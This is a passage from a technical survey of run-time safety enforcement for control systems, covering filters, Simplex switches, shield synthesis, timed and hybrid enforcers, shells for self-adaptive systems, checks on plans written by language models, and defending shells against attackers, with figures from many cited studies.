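A filter needs the gradient of h, which describes how h changes with each state variable, while a switch only has to check whether a state is safe. Deriving gradients by hand is tedious, but software can now do it. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) reports a simulation of five spacecraft, each with ten rules, that calculated 50 gradients per step and completed 2,000 steps in 1.43 seconds on an ordinary processor. With an implicit set, the backup controller must also be smooth, so engineers often replace hard limits on its commands with rounded curves.

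Whether a filter is fast enough depends greatly on the solver. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for spacecraft inspection filters on a radiation-tolerant processor. With an explicit set, a filter typically took 0.12 milliseconds and never more than 0.42. With an implicit set, it typically took between 0.5 and 5.6 milliseconds, depending on how finely it simulated the path, and at most 9.2. A version for slower control cycles needed a nonlinear solver and typically took 4 to 15 milliseconds, but in some cases it was still running when the researchers stopped it after 60 seconds. A shell with a fixed deadline must allow for even rare cases like these. An older MATLAB implementation in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) averaged 0.54 seconds per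 decision in a simulation with steps of 0.01 seconds, which is far too slow for real-time use.

Switches are probably easier to certify than filters because engineers can verify the monitor, the backup and the switching logic separately. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft used the Simplex design, and a later version also allowed filters. Van Wijk and colleagues warn that certification rules may exclude shells that solve large optimisation problems during operation. Their closed-form solution avoids such optimisation, but engineers still have to verify the model and the backup controller.

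Dunlap's 2021 comparison recommends filters for physical tests and operational use when the processor can handle them, mainly because they interfere less with the primary controller and deal better with multiple rules together. It recommends switches when computing power is scarce.

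## Enforcing rules on sequences of events

Switches and filters check the physical state a command leads to, but many safety rules concern the order and timing of events. For example, a press must not close while its guard is open, and traffic lights must show red on both roads before green passes from one to the other. To apply such a rule, a shell has to keep track of past events. Engineers usually represent this history with an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that show which state each event leads to. An enforcer is a shell that uses an automaton to edit a sequence of events so that it obeys the rule.

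### Stopping a program and editing its actions

The theory started with ordinary computer programs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that follow a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. For example, a rule may forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The security automaton for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor terminates the program if it tries to send one after reading a file.

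Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. The rule about files and messages is a safety property, but "every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not, because the service could still arrive however long a customer has waited. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything else after a payment, but it cannot make the provider deliver the service.

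A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that no request may wait longer than 60 seconds is violated at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation because it cannot stop time. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by terminating the program.

Edit automata, a later model, can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones, which lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties. In the payment example, an edit automaton could hold back the payment until the provider delivers the service and then release both actions. If the provider never delivers, the customer never pays.

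Researchers judge enforcers mainly by soundness and transparency. Soundness means that the edited sequence always obeys the rule. Transparency means that the enforcer changes nothing in a sequence that already obeys it. An enforcer needs both, because a sound one may still block every event and a transparent one may still let every violation through.

Schneider saw no obstacle to using security automata in safety-critical systems, but a physical machine keeps moving after its control program ends. Stopping is a sound response for a program, except where a deadline applies, because a stopped program takes no further steps. An aircraft with no controller, however, soon breaks several rules. Holding actions back until the enforcer has seen the rest of the sequence also fails, since a brake command may then come too late.

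### Answering in every cycle

A controller in a feedback loop has to produce outputs in every cycle, as the programmable logic controllers in factories do. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, designed an enforcer for such loops. It may change an event but not block, delay or add one, and it cannot take back what it has released. Each cycle has five steps:

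1. The enforcer reads the inputs.
2. If no output could make these inputs acceptable under the rule, the enforcer replaces them.
3. The controller calculates its outputs from the inputs it receives.
4. If the inputs and outputs together would break the rule, the enforcer replaces the outputs.
5. The enforcer releases the result and updates the state of its automaton.

In the main case study, a simulated pacemaker, the enforcer stopped the pacemaker from receiving signals from the upper and lower heart chambers at the same time and from stimulating both at once. Across eight test programs on a 1 GHz processor, enforcement lengthened the average cycle by 0.4 to 1.1 microseconds, or 12 to 39 per cent.

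Pinisetty and colleagues prove that such an enforcer exists if and only if every permitted state of the automaton has at least one event that leads to a permitted state. If a state has no such event, the designer can forbid it and repeat the check, because forbidding one state may leave others with no permitted next state. This produces a stricter rule that an enforcer can keep, unless the starting state is itself forbidden.

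The proof does not cover the quality of the replacement event. The algorithm picks an acceptable event at random or uses one that engineers chose beforehand, and this event may be far from what the controller intended.

The proof also applies only to the events that the enforcer releases, which may differ from the real ones. Replacing an implausible heart signal makes sense because the sensor was probably wrong. But if a sensor correctly reports an open door, the enforcer could change the report to "closed", and the released events would satisfy the rule while the door stayed open.

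### A door that anyone can open

A rule about the real world is harder to enforce than a rule about signals. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Suppose a robot arm works behind a door and must not move while the door is open. The shell chooses "run" or "stop" in every cycle, and the arm takes one cycle to respond. A person may open the door at any time. If the door opens while the arm is moving, the arm breaks the rule because the stop command takes effect one cycle too late. The shell can keep the rule only by never letting the arm start, so it cannot enforce the rule and also let the arm work.

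A lock solves the problem. The person now has to press a button, and the lock releases the door one cycle later.

| Cycle | Person | Door | Arm | Shell's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Locked | Moving | Run |
| 2 | Presses the button | Locked | Moving | Stop |
| 3 | Opens the door | Open | Still | Stop |
| 4 | Closes the door | Locked again | Still | Run |
| 5 | | Locked | Moving | Run |

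The person can still ask to enter at any moment, but the shell now receives the request one cycle before they can enter. If the arm takes four cycles to stop, the lock must hold for four cycles. The guarantee also depends on the lock working, and it covers only what the rule mentions. For example, the rule does not prevent the arm from starting in cycle 4 while somebody stands behind the closed door.

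### Computing a shield as a game

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) automated this kind of reasoning by treating the rule as a game. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and then the system chooses the outputs. The system loses if the game ever reaches a forbidden state.

To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all permitted states. It removes every state in which the environment has a move after which every output leads out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, which plays the same role as the viability kernel of a moving car.

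Without the lock, the arm is either moving or still at the start of a cycle. The algorithm removes "moving" because the person might open the door. It keeps "still" because the shell can always respond with "stop". With the lock, each state also records whether the door is locked. The algorithm then removes only "moving with the door unlocked" and keeps the other three states.

A shield passes on the controller's output as long as it leads to a state in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes an output that does, and deviates from the controller as briefly as possible. Bloem and colleagues let the shield deviate for at most k consecutive steps after a controller mistake. If the controller makes a second mistake during this period, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rule but no longer tries to keep its changes small. In 2016, Chao Wang, a co-author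 of the 2015 paper, and two colleagues extended the method to handle bursts of mistakes.

The main example in the 2015 paper is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads may never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not pass directly from one road to the other. If the farm road has green and the controller turns both lights green, the shield has to correct the output, but it cannot determine whether the intended output was to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red. The shield therefore tracks both possibilities until a later output rules one out. It counts a second mistake only if an output fits neither.

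The researchers hid two bugs in a traffic light controller and ran it with the shield. One bug made the controller, in a rare situation, switch the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield inserted one step of red on both roads and let the highway turn green in the next step. Keeping the farm road green would also have been safe in the first step, but would have required another correction in the second. The other bug left the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield turned that light red.

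The tool built this shield in a fraction of a second, and the circuit had 5 memory cells and 41 logic gates. Some larger rules for a bus arbiter, which decides which part of a chip may use a shared data channel, took much longer. The tool took 0.1 seconds for a rule with 12 states and 3 outputs and 242 seconds for one with 18 states and 4 outputs, but it had not finished after an hour for one with 12 states and 7 outputs. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of states in the rule. Bloem and colleagues consider this acceptable because critical rules tend to be small.

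The algorithm uses only the rule, so its running time does not depend on the size of the controller, and the same shield works with any controller. A similar enforcer could check a managing system's decisions to adapt.

Some rules have no shield with a bounded recovery, even if a controller could easily obey them. Suppose a plant must either run pump A without pump B forever or leave pump A off forever. If the controller starts with both pumps on, the shield has to commit to one option. If the shield turns off pump B and the controller then turns pump A off for good, the shield has to override the controller permanently after a single mistake.

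### Rules about measured quantities

The 2015 shields handle only signals that are on or off. An engineer can use thresholds to turn a measurement into such signals, but the shield may then require an impossible combination of them. For example, a petrol engine's air-fuel ratio may have to stay within 20 per cent of its target in one mode and within 2 per cent in another. A shield that treats these limits as unrelated signals could require an error that is below 2 per cent but above 20 per cent.

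*Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) excludes such combinations while solving the game. When a correction is necessary, the shield predicts a value from the signal's recent history and uses it if it satisfies the rule. Otherwise a solver finds a permitted value close to the recent average, so that the signal does not jump unnecessarily.

Wu and colleagues built shields for 13 sets of rules, including rules for engines, cars, drones, insulin doses and water tanks. Each shield took 0.08 to 1.15 seconds to build and had 6 to 164 states. On a desktop-class processor, a shield took less than a microsecond per step when it changed nothing and less than half a millisecond when it made a correction.

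In the engine test, the shield kept the reported error of the air-fuel ratio within its limits but did not change the mixture in the engine. Wu and colleagues explain that the shield was meant to protect other components that use the signal. For physical safety, it would have to correct something that an actuator carries out, such as the amount of fuel.

In a driving test, a car had to wait at a junction for another vehicle, and the researchers injected an error to make it accelerate. Without the shield it would have crashed, and with the shield it stayed where it was. But the shield works without a model of how the car moves, so it may choose a speed that the brakes cannot deliver unless engineers add the car's physical limits to the rules.

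### Deadlines

Schneider's monitors could not enforce deadlines because they could only stop a program. A shell that can act on its own can meet a deadline by acting just before it expires. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) builds such shields from timed automata, which add clocks to an automaton's states and arrows. If a warning light must blink at least once every three seconds, the shield waits for the controller to blink it and steps in only when any further delay would break the rule.

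A timed shield can also sit in front of the controller and list the actions that are safe at that moment, including whether the controller may wait. The controller still chooses the action, but this works only if it accepts the list.

Handing control back after a fault is difficult because the shield cannot observe the controller's internal state. The shield therefore tracks several models of what might have gone wrong, such as a clock that reset too early, and discards those that do not fit the controller's later outputs. It returns control when the remaining models agree. This method assumes a single temporary fault of a type the designers anticipated, and covering every possible fault takes an exponential number of models.

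The researchers tested the approach on simulated platoons of cars. A learned controller had to keep the cars close together but more than 5 metres apart, while the leading car changed its acceleration at random. No run with a shield ended in a crash. The table gives the number of crashes in 1,000 runs without a shield and the average reward, which was higher when the cars were closer together.

| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a shield added after training | Reward with a shield during and after training |
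|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

(The paper gives the number of runs as both 1,000 and 10,000, but only 1,000 fits its average times before a crash.)

With four cars, the shield prevented 13 crashes but reduced the reward by about a third. It has to allow for the worst the leading car could do, such as braking hard from full speed, which rarely occurs in a random sequence. Controllers trained with the shield did worse in every reported comparison than those given it after training. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues say this effect needs more experiments.

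### Enforcement with hybrid automata

Unlike clocks, quantities such as distance and temperature change at different rates. A hybrid automaton gives each mode of a system its own equations for continuous change. In a thermostat, for example, the temperature follows one equation while the heater is on and another while it is off. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses these automata as rules. Its enforcer checks the controller's command at regular intervals and calculates how the system will change before the next check. It can suppress or delay a command, or insert one between two checks. Soundness must therefore hold at every instant, and transparency also forbids unnecessary insertions.

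The only case study is a simulated cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. That car drives at a constant 13.9 m/s, and the controlled car starts 95 metres behind it at 10 m/s. The faulty controller accelerates for too long, and without the enforcer the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. With one command per second, the enforcer intervened four times:

- At 1 second, the controller asked to accelerate. The automaton allows this only above 100 metres, so the enforcer delayed the command until 1.29 seconds, when the gap had grown enough.
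- At 5.22 seconds, the gap had shrunk to 100 metres again, and the enforcer inserted a command to hold the speed.
- At 9 seconds, it suppressed another command to accelerate.
- At 10.67 seconds, with 70 metres left, it inserted a command to slow down.

After 15 seconds the gap was still 56 metres. When the gap was 70 metres, the car was approaching the one in front by 5.5 m/s, and slowing at 1 m/s² would have matched the speeds before the gap shrank by more than about 15 metres. The enforcer could therefore have waited until the gap was about 25 metres. It was transparent with respect to the automaton, but the automaton is much stricter than the 10-metre rule, and under that rule the first intervention was a nuisance activation. A wide margin would be sensible if the front car could brake, but in the model it never does.

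Sarwar and colleagues call a rule enforceable if, from every permitted state, some action leads to a permitted state. This condition is too weak for moving machines because it tests the constraint set instead of the safe set. A car 11 metres behind a much slower one could pass the test by switching to braking and still come within 10 metres. The case study avoids this because the researchers took the automaton's thresholds from a precomputed curve of the highest safe speed at each distance.

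The method also works only for classes of hybrid automata whose future states a computer can always calculate, such as timed automata. Sarwar and colleagues leave more general nonlinear systems to future work. On a laptop, their enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event, which is less than half a per cent of the test's one-second cycle but would be nearly half of a 10-millisecond cycle. They report no worst-case time.

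## Shells around systems that change themselves

Engineers verify a shell for a machine with a particular mass, brakes and control-cycle interval. A self-adaptive system can change any of these while it runs, so a shell that is correct for one configuration may be wrong for the next. For example, the cruise-control enforcer in the previous section relies on speed limits that its designers calculated beforehand, and its automaton has no variable for a frozen road.

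### What can change

The easiest case is a change to the controller alone. The managing system may retune it, retrain a neural network or load a different program, while the body, motors and surroundings stay the same. A shell that treats the controller as a black box needs no update, because its safety proof does not depend on the controller.

Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, swap controllers at run time. A neural network steers a small racing car around a square track. Its developers had verified that it avoids the walls, but had not trained it for a pedestrian or a slower car ahead. Instead of retraining it, Pearce and colleagues add a manager that chooses among groups of existing controllers in every cycle. Normal driving combines the network with full throttle. If the laser scanner finds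 an object within 1.2 units ahead, the manager stops using that group until six readings in a row are clear. One of the other groups follows the car in front, and another swerves and brakes to a halt.

The manager needs no information about how the network works, but it does need information about how the car moves, because it accepts the car-following group only if the requested deceleration is enough to prevent a crash. The approach has a gap, since a proof about steering at full throttle does not automatically cover the same steering at other speeds.

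Changes in the physics or the surroundings are harder to handle because they change the safe set itself. Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall and ice halves its braking to 0.5 m/s². Its highest safe speed falls from 4 m/s to about 2.8 m/s. At 3 m/s the shell's old formula still gives a comfortable margin of h = 7, but the car will hit the wall at 1 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. A heavy load or a damaged brake has a similar effect. Knowing more about the controller would not help, so the shell has to either measure the new braking strength or always assume the weakest braking the car might have, which limits the car to lower speeds on dry roads too.

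A shell that updates itself to match the physics adds a third kind of change. If the car is moving at 3.5 m/s when the shell switches to the lower braking value, the switch puts the car outside the safe set. The update is correct but too late, and even full braking can only reduce the impact speed to about 2.1 m/s.

An adaptation can also change the shell by accident. Suppose the managing system saves power by running the control cycle every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.1. A Simplex shell that had to switch to full braking at about 3.8 m/s must now switch at about 3.1 m/s, because a single cycle of full throttle lasts five times as long. A shell that kept the old threshold could let the car hit the wall at 2.6 m/s, although the car, the road and the primary controller have not changed. Engineers who rely on a black-box shell therefore have to prevent the managing system from changing the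 shell's sensors, actuators, timing or processor share.

### Where the shell sits

The managing system adapts the managed system through a MAPE-K loop, which monitors, analyses, plans and executes. A shell can sit in three places relative to this loop.

| Position | What it checks | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the managed system, at the actuators | Every command | Dangerous commands, whether a faulty controller or a bad adaptation caused them | Plans that use up the safe options while each command still looks harmless |
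| Around the loop's decisions, between planning and execution | Every proposed change | Routes, settings or configurations that break a rule | Faults that occur between adaptations |
| Around the whole system, as a second MAPE-K loop | Many observations over time | Slow faults and problems that need a coordinated response | Anything faster than its own cycle |

A shell at the delivery drone's motors could prevent a collision with a crane. But unless its rules covered the battery, it would let the drone fly too far to reach a charging pad. A check on new routes would reject that plan, but would not detect a motor failure during the flight.

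*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues for the second position. It objects that MAPE-K makes one layer responsible for both planning and execution, because nobody can guarantee any limit on what a planner does if it can execute its own plans. Its model adds a validation phase between planning and execution, carried out by a separate, deterministic layer. The model concerns information systems, but the argument applies equally to a drone whose planner can write waypoints directly into the flight controller.

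The speed of the loop at each position limits what a shell there can do. Control loops often repeat every 10 to 50 milliseconds, while the slower loops described below take between a tenth of a second and a quarter of an hour per decision. At 4 m/s, the car travels 0.4 metres in a tenth of a second and 3.6 kilometres in a quarter of an hour. A slow check is therefore useful only if the machine can remain safe in its present configuration until the check finishes. A moving machine usually needs a fast shell at the actuators as well.

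Engineers can also make the adaptation loop itself fast. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) describes a robot that runs a whole MAPE-K loop within one 50-millisecond control cycle. The robot follows a painted line with a single camera. If it loses the line, it turns on the spot to search, and if that fails, it drives back to a position it saved earlier. It recovered from 86.6 per cent of 119 simulated losses, in a median of 3.26 seconds.

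Berntzen and colleagues chose this design because a separate adaptation manager would add too much delay on cheap hardware. They accept that it gives up modularity, so engineers cannot develop and verify the adaptation logic independently. The design also has no boundary between planning and execution where a shell could check decisions, so a shell for this robot would have to be placed at the motors.

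### A shell built as a second loop

The Runtime Safety Enforcement framework uses the third position. Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra (2025), in *A component framework for the runtime enforcement of safety properties*, divide the work into five stages:

1. Engineers write the safety rules, list the signals that the shell can read or change, and choose a response to each violation.
2. They express the rules and responses as an abstract state machine, a kind of pseudocode with an exact mathematical meaning, and verify it.
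3. They connect the framework's ready-made components to the system, usually with some hand-written code.
4. The shell runs beside the system and executes the state machine on live data.
5. Engineers revise the rules when requirements change.

In black-box enforcement, the shell checks the system's inputs and outputs and blocks unsafe ones. In gray-box enforcement, it also reads selected internal signals, and a MAPE-K loop plans a change to the system's behaviour.

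The first case study is a pill dispenser. Before use, the shell compares the pills and their timetable with the doctor's prescription and locks the dispenser if they differ. During use, it reschedules missed pills and keeps interfering medicines apart. In one simulated run, a patient took a pill at 6:16 instead of 6:00. This left too little time before another medicine due at 12:10, so the shell cancelled the 12:10 dose. Cancelling it satisfies the rule about interference, but the patient misses a dose. Even a verified enforcer is limited by the response its designers chose, and here postponing the second medicine by 16 minutes would have restored the original gap, which was long enough.

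The second case study is the Mechanical Ventilator Milano, which engineers developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The shell rejects settings outside fixed limits. For example, the time the ventilator waits for a patient to start a breath must be between 10 and 60 seconds. If a patient in the supported-breathing mode does not start a breath within the set time, the shell switches the ventilator to a mode that breathes for the patient. The ventilator's own software already does this, so the shell's switch matters only if that software fails. The shell also switches back to supported breathing after three spontaneous breaths in a row. Bonfanti and colleagues could not test the real device, so they ran its software on one computer and the shell on another.

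The shell responded as intended in the four scenarios that Bonfanti and colleagues describe. Interventions took 109 to 134 milliseconds for the dispenser, and 126 and 187 milliseconds in the two ventilator scenarios, about 90 per cent of the total running time in those cycles. They attribute the delay mainly to the program that executes the state machine, which its developers did not write for speed. But by their figures, the state machine accounts for only about a quarter of the shell's time, so speeding it up would not remove most of the delay.

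They consider the delay acceptable for the dispenser but say that the ventilator needs a faster version. However, 126 milliseconds is short compared with a wait of at least 10 seconds for a breath. The time limit on the state machine is a more serious problem, because if the state machine runs too long, the framework returns control without enforcing anything. The ventilator could then lose its shell just when its main software has also failed. Stopping the ventilator would be no better, because its safe mode opens a valve so that patients can breathe by themselves, which a patient who has stopped breathing cannot do.

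### Certificates with conditions

When conditions vary, a fixed rule has to assume the worst of them. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, show the cost for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leader, and software controls the follower's speed. The minimum safe distance is

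d = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2·b) - w²/(2·c)

where v is the follower's speed, w the leader's speed and ρ the follower's reaction time. The follower may accelerate at up to a before it reacts, and then brakes at b or harder. The leader brakes at c at most. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

If both trucks drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 1, b = 6 and c = 7 m/s², the safe distance is 16.6 metres. It rises to 23.6 metres if a heavy load reduces the follower's braking to 5 m/s². A single distance that also covered a follower braking at 2 m/s² on ice behind a leader on dry road would be 86.6 metres, and the follower would lose most of the benefit of the slipstream.

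Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, move the last step of certification to run time. Before operation, each manufacturer certifies a list of guarantees together with the conditions for each. During operation, the trucks exchange these lists and check which conditions hold. The follower truck in the example has three levels:

| Follower's guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Safe at a short distance | Radio delay below 300 milliseconds, follower's speed measurement working, reported leader speed at most 2 km/h too high |
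| Safe at a medium distance | The same, but reported leader speed at most 4 km/h too high |
| No safe platooning | None |

The leader can guarantee the 2 km/h limit only while it has two working speed measurements, one from the wheels and one calculated from the engine speed. If the wheel measurement fails, the leader guarantees 4 km/h instead, and the follower switches to the medium distance. With the numbers above, the error allowance grows from about 1.6 to 3.1 metres, but the platoon can continue.

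Engineers have to foresee every condition in the list, and a run-time monitor must be dependable enough for the hazard, which here means meeting the strictest level in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. The example could also adapt more, since it monitors radio delay and speed but assumes fixed worst-case values for braking. Every trip therefore still needs extra distance to allow for ice and heavy loads. Reich and colleagues worked through the design but report no driving tests.

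*Runtime safety assurance for adaptive cyber-physical systems* (2018) applies certificates of this kind to a car that repairs itself. When a service fails, the car replaces it with another that can do the same job, and uses contracts between components to rebuild the safety argument for the new configuration.

### Recalculating risk after each change

A new configuration may also contain software with known security holes. SAFT-GT, a toolset that Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging safety and security in complex systems*, estimates this risk with attack-fault trees. These join fault trees, which show how smaller failures can combine to cause an accident, with attack trees, which show how an attacker's steps can combine to reach a goal. In the main example, a drone may hit a person because a rotor breaks, or because an attacker floods its network and control messages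 get lost.

Safety engineers write the fault trees by hand and mark the events that an attacker could cause. After each reconfiguration, the tools identify the running software components and how they communicate, look up the components' published vulnerabilities, and attach matching attack trees. A model checker, a program that analyses a formal model exhaustively, then calculates the mean time until the accident.

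The attack rates come from a public score that estimates the probability p that somebody will exploit a vulnerability. The tools treat p as the probability of a successful attack within 30 days and convert it to a constant rate:

λ = -ln(1 - p) / (30 days)

For p = 0.1, the mean time to an attack is about 285 days. If either of two such vulnerabilities were enough to cause the accident, the mean would fall to about 142 days, and switching off one of the affected components would bring it back to about 285. The managing system can use such comparisons when it plans its next adaptation.

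Pekaric and colleagues warn against reading the results as absolute predictions, because attackers choose when to attack and real exploit probabilities vary. Only differences between configurations are meaningful. A longer mean time indicates lower risk, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

In the laboratory, the drone's software had 21 communicating programs and 265 detected dependencies. The tools searched about 272,400 database entries and found 77 relevant vulnerabilities. A complete run took about 15 minutes, including nine for building attack trees and under five for tracing dependencies. The model checker took only three or four seconds per hazard. The run starts after the reconfiguration, so the drone may fly in a riskier configuration for 15 minutes before the result arrives. If the managing system has only a few possible configurations, analysing them before the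 flight, and again whenever the vulnerability database changes, would be safer.

Seven researchers assessed the approach in a two-hour workshop. Six rated it relevant or very relevant overall, but only one rated it applicable, and six were neutral. They had seen presentations but had not used the tools, and they rated applicability before the presentation on combining the trees. One warned that a system that can change itself significantly while running gives attackers many new ways to influence it.

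### Generative models as planners

Generative models could plan adaptations that nobody programmed. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys possible uses in each stage of MAPE-K. Language models can turn logs into structured data for the monitor, propose adaptation plans, and learn from plans that failed. Several models with different roles can exchange messages about a decision. Much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, because Li and colleagues found few publications that apply generative AI to self-adaptive systems.

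A generated plan can look sensible and still be wrong, so safety depends on what the system checks before running it. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) tested a strict rule that no plan runs until a model checker has verified it. In their main test, a simulated robot on a grid must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. A plan is a short list of rules, such as "take any move that leads closer to the next goal and cannot slip into the obstacle's path".

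Before each run, the adaptation manager builds a model of the new map and calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement. If the current plan passes, the manager keeps it. Otherwise it tries the other plans in its library, and if none passes, it requests a new one from a language model. When a draft fails, the checker reports where the draft went wrong and how risky each possible move was at that point. In one case, the language model then added a condition that excluded risky moves.

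On new random maps, plans written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 91 per cent of the checks, compared with 77 per cent for the best learned alternative. The feedback mattered, since the model's first drafts passed, on average, on only half of the random maps it had been shown. In a simplified Pac-Man game, no plan passed for games longer than 20 steps. After 13 failed attempts to generate one, the manager postponed the run.

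Checking a stored plan took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808 seconds. Both happen before a run starts, when the robot can wait. A drone in the air would need a backup controller to keep it safe during a 13-minute wait for a new plan.

A "verified" plan can still be unsafe, because the requirements allow the robot to hit the obstacle with a probability of up to 30 per cent on each leg, which no real warehouse would accept. Stricter limits would presumably reduce the share of plans that pass. The guarantee also depends on the model of the robot. If a wet floor makes the robot slip more often than the model assumes, the calculated probabilities no longer apply, and a shell at the motors has to prevent collisions.

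*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, describes other checks. SafeGate rejects unsafe commands before a model writes any code, then uses a logic solver to verify conditions such as when the robot must abort. RoboGuard uses a trusted language model to turn safety rules into temporal logic, then builds a controller that follows the proposed plan as far as the rules allow. According to the survey, these guarantees hold only relative to the specification and the system model, and writing a correct specification is error-prone. In one case study it cites, GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was correct remained unresolved. A misunderstanding can pass the check when a language model writes both the rules and the plan.

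### Who checks a checker that adapts?

If a shell adapts to changes in the system it protects, something has to check the shell's changes. If the checker is also adaptive, it needs its own checker, and so on.

The Runtime Safety Enforcement framework mostly avoids this regress by restricting changes. Engineers can edit the blocking rules during operation, but the software applies an edit only when no enforcement is under way, and the user interface rejects any new rule that the current state already violates. The rules that plan responses cannot change during operation, which Bonfanti and colleagues call an open challenge. Rejecting an edit makes sense when a person wants to change a rule, but when ice weakens the brakes, the true safe set shrinks whether or not the shell accepts the update.

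The best reply to the regress objection is a small, fixed core that adaptation cannot alter. Everything else may learn or rewrite itself, but no change takes effect until it passes the core's checks. Engineers then verify the core once, and regulators have a component that stays the same. In the approach of Arya and colleagues, the language model can write anything, but its output must pass the model checker. The trucks choose only among certified guarantees, and the delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues combines regions that engineers calculated beforehand.

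A fixed core still has to cope with changing physics. Suppose the car's brakes can deliver anything from 0.5 to 1 m/s². If the core always assumes 0.5, the car is safe but can never exceed 2.8 m/s at 8 metres from the wall, so it gains nothing from adaptation. If the core accepts any value that a learned estimator outputs, one wrong estimate on ice can cause a crash. As a compromise, the estimator could lower the assumed braking strength at any time, but raise it only after a short test brake that the core measures with its own sensor. If the test showed 0.8 m/s², the core would allow about 3.6 m/s at the same distance. The result stops being valid as soon as the road changes, so the core would also need a rule for how long to rely on it.

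The core also has to be simple enough to verify, and a model checker is a large program. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors or a faulty translation of the plans could undermine their results. They tested the translation on small examples and compared their results with a second checker's, which agreed to within one part in a million. These tests are good evidence that the software calculates correctly, but not that the model of the robot is right, because both checkers use the same model.

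## Defending the shell against attackers

The fixed core described above blocks unsafe adaptations, but an attacker can try to bypass its checks, feed them false readings or replace its software.

Safety calculations usually treat faults as chance events. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. That figure doesn't apply when an attacker can forge both readings at once, and two sensors of the same make probably share the same weaknesses. Attackers can also choose when to act, so a limit on how often errors occur, like the one for the learned filter of Huriot and colleagues, offers little protection.

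| What the attacker controls | Do the mechanisms that handle faults still work? | What the shell also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Mostly. Simplex switches, exact filters and shields assume nothing about the commands they check | Separation, so that the attacker cannot reach the shell from the primary controller |
| Sensor data | Only against crude forgeries. The shell keeps the false state safe, not the real one | Independent sensors, and commands that are safe in every plausible state |
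| Network | Partly. Deadlines expose lost or late messages, but false messages that arrive on time can pass | Cryptographic proof of each sender, and a backup that works without the network |
| The shell | No. The attacker can switch off the protection or misuse the shell's authority | Read-only software, few connections, and a further protection outside the shell |

Attackers reached the safety system of an industrial plant in 2017, so the last row of the table is a practical concern. An attack can also involve more than one row. Khan and Tomić point out that monitors covering only the network or only the control software miss attacks that involve both.

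### Timing as a warning sign

A Simplex switch reacts to a compromised controller only when the machine gets close to danger. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adds an earlier warning based on timing. Control software does almost the same work in every cycle, so each cycle takes almost the same time, and malicious code running alongside it usually changes that time.

In their Secure System Simplex Architecture, or S3A, the primary controller runs on an ordinary computer. The monitor, the backup controller and the switch run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The sensors and motor connect only to the FPGA. Each cycle works as follows:

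1. The FPGA passes the sensor readings to the computer.
2. The computer sends a short message when the control calculation starts and another when it ends. It also sends regular messages while idle, so that malicious code cannot hide in the spare time.
3. The FPGA checks that the gaps between messages are neither too short nor too long.
4. The FPGA also checks the state of the machine, as in ordinary Simplex.
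5. If either check fails, the backup takes over.

Mohan and colleagues tested S3A on a real inverted pendulum. The control calculation took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA allowed 4.6 to 5.7, so it detected an overrun within 5.7 microseconds. Each message took 0.05 microseconds of processor time. When the researchers relied on the physical check alone and drove the motor at full voltage to topple the pendulum, detection took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, which does not fit five cycles at 50 per second.)

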